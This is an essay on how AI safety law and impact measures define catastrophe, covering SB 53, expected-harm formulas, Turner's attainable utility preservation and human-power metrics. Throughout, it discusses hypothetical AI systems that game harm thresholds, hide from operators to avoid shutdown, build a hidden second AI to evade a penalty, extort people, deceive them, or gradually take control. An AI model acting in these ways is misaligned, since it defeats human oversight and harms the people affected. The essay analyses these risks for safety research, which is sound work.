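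The original RAISE Act was more specific about harm that another person inflicts. Under the New York State Senate's text, such harm counted against a developer only if, among other conditions, the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in it and the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable. But "substantial" is about as vague as "material". The amended Act leaves developers free to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible.

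Courts can tolerate this vagueness because a judge hears the evidence after the act. An AI has to decide beforehand, and one that wanted to help the terrorists could easily persuade itself that its help was minor. Its designers could replace the word with a number, for example by ruling out any help that raises an attack's chance of success by more than one percentage point. Choosing the number would require a value judgement from the designers, but the AI would need only a forecast to apply it.

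The phrase "single incident" is also open to abuse. An AI that steals $5 million from each of 1,000 companies has taken $5 billion, but each theft is far below the threshold, and a lawyer could argue that they are separate incidents. The words "scheme, or course of conduct" in the July draft would have made that argument much harder. A series of smaller losses can also evade Greaves's formula, so in both cases the designers would have to say in advance which events to add together.

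California defines the second kind of conduct on its list largely by reference to criminal law. A surgeon and an attacker may both cut someone with a knife, and the law distinguishes them by consent and purpose. Legislators and judges have recorded such value judgements for centuries, so an AI can look up many of the answers. No such record exists for "meaningful human oversight". If an employee approves 10,000 of a model's actions in an hour by holding down a key, a human has technically supervised them all, but somebody must still decide whether that supervision was meaningful.

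### Comparing with what would have happened anyway

Counting the harm caused by an AI means comparing the world with one in which the AI acted differently. SB 53's exclusion for public information is a limited version of this comparison. A developer is not responsible for the risk from a dangerous recipe if a library book contains the same recipe, but the exclusion does not apply if the only other source is a rival company's AI. The baseline is a world with libraries and search engines but without models of this kind. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI's safety framework instead compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Either baseline can be reasonable, and the AI does not have to choose between them.

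The comparison becomes harder when one action kills some people and saves others. Suppose an AI proposes a vaccination campaign that will save 100,000 lives but kill 60 people through a rare reaction. A rule against causing more than 50 deaths would forbid the campaign. A rule that subtracted the lives saved would allow it, but would also allow the AI to kill 1,000 people to save 2,000. Ethicists have long disagreed about whether saving one person can make up for killing another. The designers can choose an answer before the AI acts, but they may regret it in cases they did not foresee.

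SB 53 avoids this false alarm because it counts only deaths that result from the kinds of conduct it lists. An AI that plans a vaccination campaign does not build a weapon, commit a crime or evade anyone's control, so the 60 deaths don't count. Whether an event qualifies therefore depends heavily on the list, and less on the numbers than it appears. The list also leaves gaps, since an AI running a water system could poison a city by mistake without doing anything on it.

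### Expected harm

A threshold also treats every event above it alike. Fifty-one deaths and the death of everyone are both catastrophes under SB 53, and the Act doesn't specify how probable either must be before the risk is "material". A proposal from July 2026 deals with both problems by multiplying harm by its probability. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, want AI companies to share a common minimum standard that outsiders can check. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they estimate the harm that AI adds:

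added harm = Σ (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

N is the number of attempted attacks in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from a successful attack. The subscript 1 marks values with AI, and 0 marks values without it. The sum runs over the different kinds of attack. For example, if criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed and each success costs $2 million, the baseline harm is $200 million. If AI raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 20%, the harm rises to $600 million, so AI has added $400 million.

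Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI. They calculate that unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $68 billion. To keep the added harm below SB 53's $1 billion threshold, safeguards would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level. Most of the inputs are their own illustrative guesses, and they leave out AI's help to defenders. However, even if defenders prevented all the added harm from phishing and other common attacks, which make up 73% of the total, about $18 billion would remain.

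Anterola and colleagues point out that their figure is only loosely comparable with SB 53's, because theirs is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes, while the Act requires $1 billion from one incident. Humans would also be in charge of many of those crimes, which puts them outside the Act's clause on cyberattacks. So a model could far exceed the proposed standard without posing a catastrophic risk as California defines it.

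Adding up expected harm requires a common unit. For cyberattacks the unit is dollars, and comparing financial losses with deaths requires a dollar value for a life, such as the one the US Department of Transportation uses. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues instead count casualties and compare them with SB 53's figure of 50 people, which avoids what they call a "contestable conversion parameter". They find too little evidence to set any threshold for biological weapons.

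Multiplying deaths by their probability is a value judgement. A plan with a one-in-100-million chance of killing all 8 billion people has 80 expected deaths, so it ranks as worse than a plan that is certain to kill 60. Some people would think the first plan obviously worse because it risks the whole future, while others would ignore a chance that small. An AI can apply the formula without having an opinion on this, and it will get the same answer every time.

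The proposal's actual trigger for cyber risk is simpler than the formula. A model needs stronger safeguards if tests show it can sometimes complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues note that this trigger would stand even if their dollar figures changed. The trigger is close to a purely mechanical measurement, but it measures what a model can do, and people still have to judge which abilities lead to catastrophe.

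### A loss of control that kills nobody

Expected harm works only where someone can describe how an AI would cause the damage. Anterola and colleagues drop it for AI that automates AI research, which they think could worsen several other risks, including concentration of power and loss of control over AI systems. They propose watching for sudden jumps in the rate of AI progress instead.

Suppose AI systems permanently take over every important decision in government and business, and nobody dies. People keep their houses and savings and live comfortably, but can no longer change anything that matters. Many writers on existential catastrophe would count this as one. Under SB 53 it isn't even a catastrophic risk, because evading human control counts only if it leads to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of property damage. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death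 or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk, which again depends on the casualty and damage thresholds.

California's legislators had this danger in mind, since the Act's opening findings list "loss of control" as a possible source of catastrophic risk. They may have assumed that loss of control would lead to violence. The definition covers many such cases because it concerns foreseeable risks, so a developer who expects an escaped AI to kill people has to deal with the risk before anyone is hurt. A takeover might also meet the definition incidentally if the AI seized more than $1 billion of property. But an AI could avoid that threshold by leaving property in its owners' names while controlling what they could do with it.

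Lowering the thresholds would not help, because an event with no casualties and no damage would fall below any positive number. Legislators could assign a dollar value to lost control and add it to the total, as they have in effect done for lost lives. They would have to decide what a comfortable life without freedom is worth, but they could do that in advance, as with their other choices. It would be harder to tell officials, or an AI, how to measure how much control people had lost, because they cannot count it like deaths or appraise it like buildings.

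## Turner's objective catastrophes and the objections to them

California's definition excludes a bloodless takeover because nobody can count lost control the way they count deaths. Alex Turner has proposed something closer to a measure of control. In a 2018 list of criteria, he said that impact measures should work without information about human values. His proposal measures how much an action changes an agent's ability to achieve goals, which an AI can estimate without knowing what goals people have. He also bases a definition of catastrophe on this idea.

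### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, named the method attainable utility preservation. The designers give an AI its task and also a set of auxiliary goals, which it never has to pursue. A goal's attainable utility is how well the AI could achieve it from its present situation if it tried. For each possible action, the AI estimates these values twice, once supposing that it takes the action and once supposing that it does nothing. The differences reduce its reward:

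reward = task reward − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / scale

Here Qᵢ(action) is how well the AI could do at goal i after taking the action, and Qᵢ(nothing) is how well it could do after waiting. The sum runs over all the auxiliary goals, and λ sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the task. The scale can be the sum of the Qᵢ(nothing), which makes the penalty a fraction of what the AI could have achieved after waiting. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) divides by the number of goals instead, so its penalty is λ times the average change.

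To illustrate the averaged version, suppose an AI has three auxiliary goals and is considering three actions:

| Action | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Carry out a small task | 9 | 8 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Seize a power grid | 30 | 25 | 20 | 17 |
| Secretly cause suffering | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 |

The small task uses up some material, which lowers the first goal's score by one point. Seizing the grid makes the AI much better at everything. Secretly causing suffering doesn't affect what the AI can do later, so there is no penalty.

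Suppose also that the small task has a reward of 1 and seizing the grid has a reward of 20. If λ is above 3, the AI does neither, because even the small task's penalty exceeds its reward. Below 3 it does the small task, until λ falls below about 1.1 and it seizes the grid instead. Designers could therefore start with a large λ and lower it until the AI does something useful, as Turner and colleagues suggest. Useful work would come before disaster, provided that disasters require much more power than reasonable plans do.

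Penalising an AI for becoming more capable helps ensure that people can switch it off and correct it. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an AI that hides from its operators keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. A penalty on any change in its abilities discourages this hiding, whereas a penalty on losses alone would not.

The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues argue that an AI's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, even when the goals have little to do with each other. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and broken equipment interferes with making every product that requires it. So an AI that preserves its ability to achieve many arbitrary goals will probably also preserve its ability to achieve the right one, even though nobody has told it which goal is right.

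They tested this in five gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back in danger, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. With random auxiliary goals and the ability to plan ahead, it passed all five tests. Krakovna's relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests. As few as five random goals were enough to avoid side effects, which supports the claim that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together. A simpler version that didn't plan ahead disabled its off-switch, because it compared only the immediate results of acting and waiting.

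The 2020 experiments used SafeLife, a much larger game in which patterns of living cells grow and die. Turner and colleagues scored side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells that its task gave it no reason to protect. The program derived a single auxiliary goal from random exploration, and the results varied by task. In the most chaotic task, the agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% of the side effects. In another task it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects, and in a third task it avoided more but earned less reward. This is decent evidence that the method prevents some damage nobody has listed. But damage in these tests consists of disturbed objects and lost options, so they can't show whether the method would prevent a harm that leaves options unchanged.

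The choice of default is a problem, as it is with other impact measures. In an example Krakovna gave on the AXRP podcast, an agent opens the front door to go shopping. If the default is to do nothing from then on, the door stays open, so the agent is penalized for closing it, even though burglars may get in otherwise. People want an agent to undo some of its effects, such as pollution from a power station it has built, but not others, such as the longer lives of patients it has cured. Krakovna thinks telling these apart may require some information about human preferences.

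### Objective and value-specific catastrophes

Turner applies the same idea to catastrophes in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (2020). An event is a catastrophe for an agent if it destroys the agent's ability to get what it wants. It is an objective catastrophe if it does this to many agents with different goals. For example, a large asteroid impact would make almost any goal on Earth hard to achieve, including raising a family, building red cubes or, for a trout, staying alive.

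A value-specific catastrophe matters only to agents with particular goals. Turner imagines creatures who care only about collections of pebbles. If all their pebbles turned into obsidian, they would lose everything they value, while people would hardly mind. In a more extreme case, an agent values only universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe, so a single tied shoe would make its universe permanently worthless to it.

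The agents in the definition don't have to exist. As Turner points out, breaking a fish tank destroys a fish's ability to live there even if the tank is empty. An AI could therefore apply the definition without finding out which agents exist or what they want. It would still need a list of possible agents and goals to test, because any event would ruin some imaginable goal.

Turner claims that most human catastrophes are objective. He tests the claim on a traumatic event that leaves people unable to get what they want but doesn't affect trout or AI systems. Although the harm seems specific to human values because only humans suffer, the same people also become worse at building red cubes, looking at blue things and surviving. Turner concludes that they have lost power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and that the event shows human minds are delicate rather than human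 goals.

This answer is plausible, but it makes the definition harder to apply. An AI could detect the asteroid by looking at its own abilities, because the asteroid harms nearly every agent on Earth. To detect the trauma, which harms only humans, it would have to estimate what humans can do.

One reader of the essay objected that an asteroid is not bad for every goal, since it would end all torture and serve almost any other goal of preventing something. The reader thought that Turner had really defined the loss of human control, which might be worth accepting to avoid something worse. If somebody were about to release an AI with the goal of harming people as much as possible, it would be better to release a paperclip maximiser first, even though that would make a catastrophe certain. Turner replied that a catastrophe need not be the worst possible outcome. He also rejected the reader's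 suggestion that humans would lose control even if a friendly AI took over. An AI that helps people get what they want leaves their ability to get it intact, so it causes no catastrophe under his definition.

### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Attainable utility preservation limits changes in the AI's own abilities, while the definition concerns the abilities of other agents, including people. Turner connects the two by conjecturing that when a goal conflicts with what people want, the optimal policy for it (the way of acting that best achieves it) tends to cause a catastrophe because it involves seeking power.

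He derives the conjecture from two sub-claims:

- As long as people still have control over the future, humanity can still achieve much of what it wants in the long term.
- Realistically, an AI has an incentive to take control from people only to gain power for its own goal.

If both are true, designers can prevent catastrophes by removing the AI's incentive to gain power. They don't have to describe what people value, and the AI doesn't have to know who the people are.

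Turner illustrates the conflict over power with two agents, Ogre and Giant, each rewarded for its own power. They have the same reward function, but this doesn't make them allies. Most of what Ogre might do takes resources that Giant is using, so Ogre gains power by removing Giant. Agents with more ordinary goals will often compete for the same resources.

Turner had some mathematical support for this part of the argument. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he proved that under fairly broad conditions, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open and avoids shutdown. He has since become uneasy about these results, writing in 2024 that they might mislead people into thinking that optimal policies are a good guide to how trained AI systems will behave.

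The conjecture allows exceptions. An AI whose best policy is to do nothing is harmless even if its goal is wrong. An AI that wants to hurt people would cause a catastrophe even without a motive to gain power. An AI might also mismanage a power grid and set off a nuclear war by accident. Turner limits the conjecture to a single capable AI and leaves out the combined effects of many people deploying such systems.

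Another reader of the essay distinguished a weaker and a stronger reading of its claim. The weaker reading is that if the best policy for a goal that isn't evil is catastrophic, it is catastrophic because of power-seeking. The stronger reading adds that most wrong goals do have catastrophic best policies. A designer who wants to prevent catastrophes by limiting power needs only the weaker reading to be true, though the stronger one affects how urgent the safeguard is.

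In 2020 Turner gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true. Assuming it is true, he gave an AI that truly doesn't gain power an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The chance of both is about 60%. He thought it much less likely that a simple formula could capture "doesn't gain power" exactly.

The first sub-claim assumes that people who keep control will use it reasonably well. Bostrom's genie scenario is a counterexample, because people have every option and may still choose a dismal future. Turner could answer that no AI caused this disaster. But an AI could persuade people to make that choice without gaining any power itself.

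### Shah's argument about Go

The main objections to Turner's approach date from 2018, before he published the conjecture. In the comments on his list of criteria for impact measures, Rohin Shah proposed adding that a measure should by itself rule out every scenario in which humanity goes extinct, while still allowing an AI to do most of what people already use AI for. Shah called this a weak requirement and doubted that any measure could meet it without information about values.

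His example was AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best players of the board game Go. If people had cared enormously about human superiority at games, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. Suppose two worlds differ only in how much people care about this. The program makes the same moves in both, so a measure that ignores what people value must produce the same result in both. It would either allow a catastrophe in one world or rule out a harmless program in the other.

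Shah generalised this into three possibilities. Impact may be value-laden, a penalty on it may fail to prevent some catastrophe, or the penalty may stop an AI from doing anything useful. He illustrated the last possibility with an AI that can earn at most 1 point and loses 2 points for doing anything at all. It never acts, so it never causes a disaster, and the penalty satisfies nearly all of Turner's criteria. Turner answered that nobody had yet found a goal that his own measure would stop an AI from pursuing in a low-impact way.

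Turner pointed out that a low-impact AI could win a game of Go while leaving people able to beat it, for instance by switching it off. This doesn't help if a single defeat is a catastrophe, but he thought that "our goals are simply not of this form." Unlike more benign events, real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different things. The measure succeeds if people can recover from the bad things an AI does.

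Shah asked whether an AI could then break a vase, since people can buy another. Turner said it could if breaking vases was its goal. With any other goal, even a small penalty would give it a reason to walk around the vase.

Shah's argument is sound against any measure that has to work whatever people value. Turner replies that he needs his measure to work only for goals like ours.

### Wei Dai and extreme suffering

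The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that people may well have the kind of goal Turner had ruled out. They might want an AI never to cause extreme suffering, including in computer simulations. A single violation would break this goal, just as a single loss would break the goal of never losing at Go.

Turner agreed that such suffering would be very bad. He also agreed that his measure did nothing to prevent harm to minds simulated inside the AI's own reasoning, which he regarded as a separate problem. But he doubted that people's basic goals include a rule that suffering must never happen, because terrible suffering has already happened and such a goal would have failed long ago. He thought people want as little suffering as possible, which they can still pursue after something terrible happens.

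Dai answered that humanity might want to avoid being responsible for extreme suffering, whatever had happened before. He added that a superintelligent AI could cause far worse suffering than any in history, so there was still a lot to lose. He worried in particular about an AI that tortures somebody, or threatens to, as extortion.

Turner's best answer was that people would switch off an AI they caught doing this. The AI couldn't achieve anything after that, so the risk of discovery adds to the penalty. In the invented example, suppose that discovery would reduce all three goals to zero. A 50% chance of discovery makes the average change 4, which is a strong deterrent, but a 1% chance makes it only 0.08, less than for the small task. Dai had suggested that the AI might force its victims to keep the secret. Turner thought this unlikely to work, and added that an AI that gained power through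 extortion would be penalized for the gain.

The deterrent also works only if the AI can predict what people would object to, since it couldn't otherwise forecast a shutdown. Predicting this requires much of the information about human values that the measure was supposed to avoid needing. However, the AI doesn't have to share people's objections, so the deterrent could still work if the AI's own goals were wrong.

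Raising λ as a precaution doesn't solve the problem, and it makes the harmful plan more attractive relative to the small task. Suppose that causing suffering would earn a reward of 0.5 and that nobody could ever find out. The penalty for this is then zero for any λ. When λ is above 1.5, the small task loses more than half its reward, so the AI prefers causing suffering.

Krakovna's later work helps explain the gap. She told the AXRP podcast that side effects matter because people may want to do other things in the same environment afterwards. If nobody would ever use the room again, it wouldn't matter whether the vase was broken. This is a reasonable explanation of why breaking a vase matters, but torture is bad while it is happening, even if it makes no later task harder. Greaves's sadist, whose victims leave no descendants, is a similar case on an enormous scale.

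Turner said preventing temporary harms was a bonus, not the measure's main purpose. Dai found this surprising, since people usually present impact measures as a way to avoid harmful side effects. A designer who accepted Turner's narrower purpose would need another safeguard against cruelty.

### Christiano and the gradual loss of control

In another part of the discussion, Turner asked critics for a terrible scenario with low objective impact. He had yet to see one.

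One commenter suggested that an AI might build a second AI solely to hide its effects from the measure. The second AI could take over unused resources and compensate for any obstacle it created so precisely that the measured change was zero. Turner replied that building the second AI would change what the first could achieve, and that he had a further check for actions that serve only to get around the penalty. The commenter doubted that such a check could catch an action that was also slightly useful. They didn't settle the matter, and Turner acknowledged that parts of his check were unresolved.

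The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a more ordinary scenario. He expected people to want AI systems that negotiate, improve institutions, predict the effects of new technology and help build safer AI. As these systems became more powerful, the world would change faster and grow more complicated. People would understand less and less of it and have to rely on AI to achieve anything, so they would no longer be choosing their own direction. Christiano thought the world was more likely to go wrong gradually, over months or years, than in a sudden disaster.

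Christiano asked in what sense this outcome involves more objective impact than the behaviour people want. Helping to run a government well has a large impact, and so does helping to run it in a way that nobody understands. A limit tight enough to prevent the second would probably prevent the first too. He thought low impact would be useful if everyone had already agreed not to transform the world and feared doing it by accident, but he didn't expect that to happen.

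Turner replied that a limit on each AI's impact would at least keep it from pushing the world very far in any direction. With a good measure of impact, the combined effect of many systems would be no greater than the sum of their limits. This could slow events down, and low-impact systems might also answer technical questions that help researchers solve alignment. But the sum of thousands of small limits can be very large. If each system takes over one routine decision, people could lose control of most decisions without any system exceeding its limit.

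Turner later conceded much of this. He wrote that it isn't clear how limiting any single agent would stop a gradual drift, and he left such combined effects out of the conjecture. His thesis opens with a similar case, in which thousands of narrow systems compete for people's attention, as Facebook's algorithms already do, and become nearly impossible to remove. He describes this as a future in which humanity has effectively lost control.

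Christiano's scenario may well eventually be an objective catastrophe by Turner's definition, because people lose the ability to achieve most of what they want. The definition would then classify the scenario correctly, but the penalty would fail to prevent it, because the penalty only compares what one AI could achieve after each of its actions with what it could achieve after doing nothing.

### A fact about human values

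Turner's answer to the Go example relies on the claim that a single event rarely ruins the world as judged by human values. He argues that much of what people care about adds up across places and times, so something bad in one place doesn't stop them from making things better elsewhere. He also argues that people have many sources of value. If they had a goal as fragile as the shoelace agent's, learning of one event in the distant past could partly ruin the whole universe for them, which he finds unrealistic.

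Turner separates this from the familiar point that values are hard to write down. A small error in a description of them would be disastrous. If a designer included everything people care about except boredom, an AI might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated forever. But people who still have energy, time and resources can build a good future without a description.

The argument is convincing about most material losses but weaker about things people regard as irreplaceable, such as a particular person, a species or a language. It also doesn't address moral rules. Someone who thinks torture is always wrong can agree that the universe may still go well after an act of torture, but insist that an AI must never commit one.

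The designers use this fairly simple fact once, when they choose the measure, much as legislators use their values when they choose a speed limit. The AI then calculates the penalty without consulting the fact again, so the measure is not value-laden in the sense that Turner borrowed from Arbital. Shah's two worlds show that the measure won't be right for every possible set of values, but a measure that suits only some values can still be value-agnostic in use.

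Turner also left values out so that the backup wouldn't fail together with the AI's goals, and this reason mostly survives. Suppose an AI wrongly learns that people want to spend all day looking at screens. This mistake doesn't change its estimate of how much power it would gain by seizing a grid, so the penalty still works. The backup does fail if the designers are wrong that human values are robust, but that is a separate mistake, and people can examine the assumption before they switch the AI on.

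The choice of auxiliary goals may introduce more value judgements. A goal chosen at random from a complete physical description of the world would mostly concern the positions of air molecules, which people don't care about. In SafeLife, an auxiliary goal based on a learned summary of the game generally worked better than one based on a random combination of what the agent saw. Neither goal contained information about human preferences, so a sensible choice need not involve values. But the researchers knew that the green cells mattered and could check whether their choice protected them, which nobody can do for everything people care about in the real world.

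Another reader of Turner's essay agreed that most objective catastrophes are also human catastrophes, but asked how stable this overlap would be under optimisation. An AI looking for the best plan the rule permits has a reason to find unusual plans that hurt people without affecting the measured abilities, so the overlap may not hold for the events it selects.

### Asking for less information about values

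Krakovna agrees with Shah that a useful impact measure probably can't be value-agnostic, but she doesn't think it has to be. In a discussion of Armstrong's bucket of water example, she argued that a measure only has to require less input about human preferences than learning human values in full would. Armstrong agreed. He thought people with very different values could still agree on what counts as low impact, so a designer would need only the values those people share.

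She described two places to put this information. If the AI has to put out a fire on the far side of the pool, the designer can lower the weight of the whole penalty, so that the penalty doesn't stop the AI from knocking over the bucket. If the water is special, the designer can give more weight to the goals or states that involve it. The designer might not have to ask people what they want, because the way they have arranged a room is already evidence of it. For example, intact vases on a table suggest that people have been careful not to break them.

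This could help with Dai's case, but adding a goal to the list would not be enough. Suppose the designer adds a fourth auxiliary goal, which scores a point for each of the next ten days without extreme suffering. If the AI tortures somebody for one day and could then stop, the attainable score falls from 10 to 9, an average change of 0.25 over the four goals. The small task also lowers the scores by one point in total, so the AI would treat the two as equally serious. The designer would have to give the new goal a far greater weight, and the AI would have to be able to recognise suffering. That requires much less than a complete theory of human values, but it is the kind of information Turner had hoped to leave out.

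Some researchers doubted that the work would be useful, including Oliver Habryka, who had supported a grant for Turner. Habryka, quoted in Turner's 2019 question *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, thought research on impact measures was very unlikely to make much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment. He said he was endorsing Turner's way of working, not this particular direction.

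Turner withdrew his list of criteria in 2020 and came to prefer examining how people get an AI to do what they want. They specify a goal, watch what the AI does and correct it, so the AI must not make what they want impossible before they have finished correcting it. He did think three criteria from Shah were about right: a measure should not depend on human values, should prevent catastrophes, and should leave the AI able to do useful things. Shah had argued that no measure could achieve all three.

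In his thesis, Turner offers attainable utility preservation as a way to reduce an agent's impact, but says he has no approach that reliably prevents AI systems from seeking power. By 2024 he thought some of the original examples were outdated, because a robot controlled by a language model would probably know that people who ask for a clean floor don't want broken vases. He suggested that his method might still help train such systems to check with people before doing anything with a large impact, or that people might simply ask them to do so.

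## Measuring the power that humans keep

Turner's penalty limits changes in the AI's own abilities, so people can lose theirs without triggering it. In 2025 and 2026 Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham proposed measuring people's abilities directly. They want an AI to increase human power, or at least keep it from falling, without knowing what anyone currently wants. If this works, a designer could define a catastrophe as a very large and lasting fall in human power, which could include a takeover that killed nobody and left people comfortable.

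### Influence without goals

An older measure is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. They defined it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and the later state of the world. Roughly, this measures in bits how much the agent's choice of action can affect that state. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results, according to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014). Someone who can bring about eight different results has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes it as a basis for robots that protect people, partly because such a robot would not need to understand human language or conventions.

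Most differences a person could make don't matter to them, which is a problem for empowerment as a measure. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that can either help a person reach any of four goals or give them a board of seven switches that affect none of those goals. With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each of three steps, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the robot's help there are only 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits, but the person can reach whichever of the four goals they want. A robot that maximises empowerment provides the board because it allows more histories.

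A designer could tell the robot to ignore the switches. For this purpose, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future count. But choosing the sensor requires knowing what matters to people.

### Counting the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count goals instead of results. A goal is a set of states of the world in which the person would have what they want. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar measure largely from axioms. It starts with how well a person could attain one goal g from the present state s:

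C(s, g) = 1 if s already satisfies g

C(s, g) = γ × (average of C over the possible next states) otherwise

C is the discounted probability that the person reaches g. If the process ends without the person reaching g, C is 0. Because γ is slightly below 1, goals that take longer count for less. To calculate the average, the AI predicts what this person would do if they wanted g, what other people would do, and what it would do itself.

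The second step combines all the person's possible goals:

I = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

I is the person's power in bits, and the sum runs over every goal on a list of things they might want. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 and rewards reliability, and Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2.

Suppose Ann might want to stay at home, go to the shop, see a doctor or visit a friend. She is already at home, and her discounted chances of managing the others are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The squares add up to 1 + 0.81 + 0.64 + 0.25 = 2.7, so she has log₂ 2.7 ≈ 1.43 bits of power, as if she could choose freely among 2.7 goals. If a robot repairs her car so that she can certainly visit her friend, it raises the sum to 3.45 and her power to 1.79 bits without needing to know whether she wants to go.

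The measure also accounts for people's limitations. A complicated machine adds little to Ann's chances if she can't work out how to use it, whereas her empowerment rises with everything the machine could do if she used it perfectly.

### Combining people and moments

An AI that considers only one person's power may reduce other people's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase one user's empowerment in small simulated worlds that also contained a bystander. The assistants could move boxes, which block people's paths. The researchers neither told the assistants to harm the bystander nor gave them a reason to avoid it. In 27–96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a reference assistant.

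Heitzig and Potham's third step therefore combines everyone's power in a way that gives more weight to people who have little:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I)

This sum has one term for each person, and ξ sets how strongly the measure disfavours inequality. In 2025 they chose ξ = 1. Suppose Ann and Ben each have one bit, which is a free choice between two goals. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1, so P is 0. If the AI takes away Ben's choice and raises Ann to 10 bits, a choice among 1,024 goals, the sum is 1 + 1/1,024 and P is slightly below 0. P stays below 0 however many bits Ann gains, so her gain can't make up for Ben's loss.

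This protection weakens as the number of people grows. If a third person, Cara, also starts with one bit, taking Ben's last choice and raising Ann and Cara to three bits each would increase P. Heitzig and Potham prove that when k others each start with one bit, their gains cannot outweigh the loss of Ben's last choice if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. A designer who wants to guarantee everyone a minimum of freedom therefore has to choose ξ based on the population size. For eight billion such people, ξ would need to be about 33.

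The last step looks ahead:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣ^t × 2^(−η × P))^ρ]

Here t is the number of steps from now, the sum runs over all future steps, and E is the average over possible futures. The discount γᵣ sets how much weight future human power gets, η makes the AI prefer power spread evenly over time, and ρ makes it avoid uncertain futures. With a γᵣ of 0.99, a term 100 steps away gets 37% of the weight of a term today, and a term 1,000 steps away gets 0.004%. A safeguard with that discount might allow a permanent loss of human power in the distant future in exchange for a modest gain now.

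### What the AI would do

Heitzig and Potham want an AI to maximise L "softly", meaning that it usually chooses actions with higher scores but does not always choose the best. They expect L to leave out important aspects of power, which an AI that maximised L fully could seriously damage. But an AI that sometimes chooses low-scoring actions is risky too. They note that if it could flip a switch that destroys the world, there would be some chance that it would.

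A 2025 experiment tested the idea in a small gridworld with one robot and one simulated person. The robot did not know the person's goal, which was behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that an AI can discover a helpful series of actions from the measure alone, but the designers had given it a complete list of possible goals, one for each open square.

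They derived other behaviour from simple mathematical models. The AI limits the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes when they have more options. It asks for confirmation before doing something irreversible. In their example, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the AI asks once more before it obeys. In the 2025 version, the AI asks twice, because that version leaves out part of what is lost by waiting. The AI also makes binding promises about how it will respond to commands, since people can achieve more when they know what their commands will do.

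One of the less attractive results involves two people who can each cooperate or defect, and an AI that controls what each believes about the other. If each wrongly expects the other to defect, both cooperate, and each has a 75% chance of reaching their goal. If their beliefs are correct, one succeeds for certain and the other has a one-in-three chance. The AI prefers to deceive them. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether the deception is undesirable, since it increases total power, but they suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs.

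An AI could also become far more powerful than people without lowering the measure. In another example, the AI opens boxes of switches and gives people the ones whose labels they can read. It keeps the rest, which is most of them, because handing them over would take time and help nobody. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks what would have to be true for AI empowerment to lead to human disempowerment. The measure depends on how the AI is likely to use its power, so a mistaken forecast of its own behaviour could hide the danger.

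### The choices that remain

Heitzig and Potham say that their measures avoid questions of meaning by relating power to the capability to bring about "any possible conditions" a human might desire. In 2025 they described only the parts of the AI's model that reflect social norms, such as people's habits and their expectations of one another, as significantly "semantically loaded". It's true that the AI never has to guess Ann's current goal or judge whether it is a good one. But someone still has to make quite a few choices:

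| Choice | Is it a value judgement? | When does someone make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which beings count | yes | once, but the AI must classify borderline beings |
| Which goals are on the list, and their weights | yes | once for a fixed list, repeatedly if the AI updates it |
| How much reliability matters (ζ) | yes | once |
| How bad unequal power is (ξ) | yes | once |
| How much later and uneven power matters (γ, γᵣ, η) | yes | once |
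| How bad uncertainty is (ρ) | yes | once |
| How hard to maximise | partly, since it depends on which errors are worse | once |
| What people would do if they had a given goal | no, but it takes a lot of psychology | in each case |

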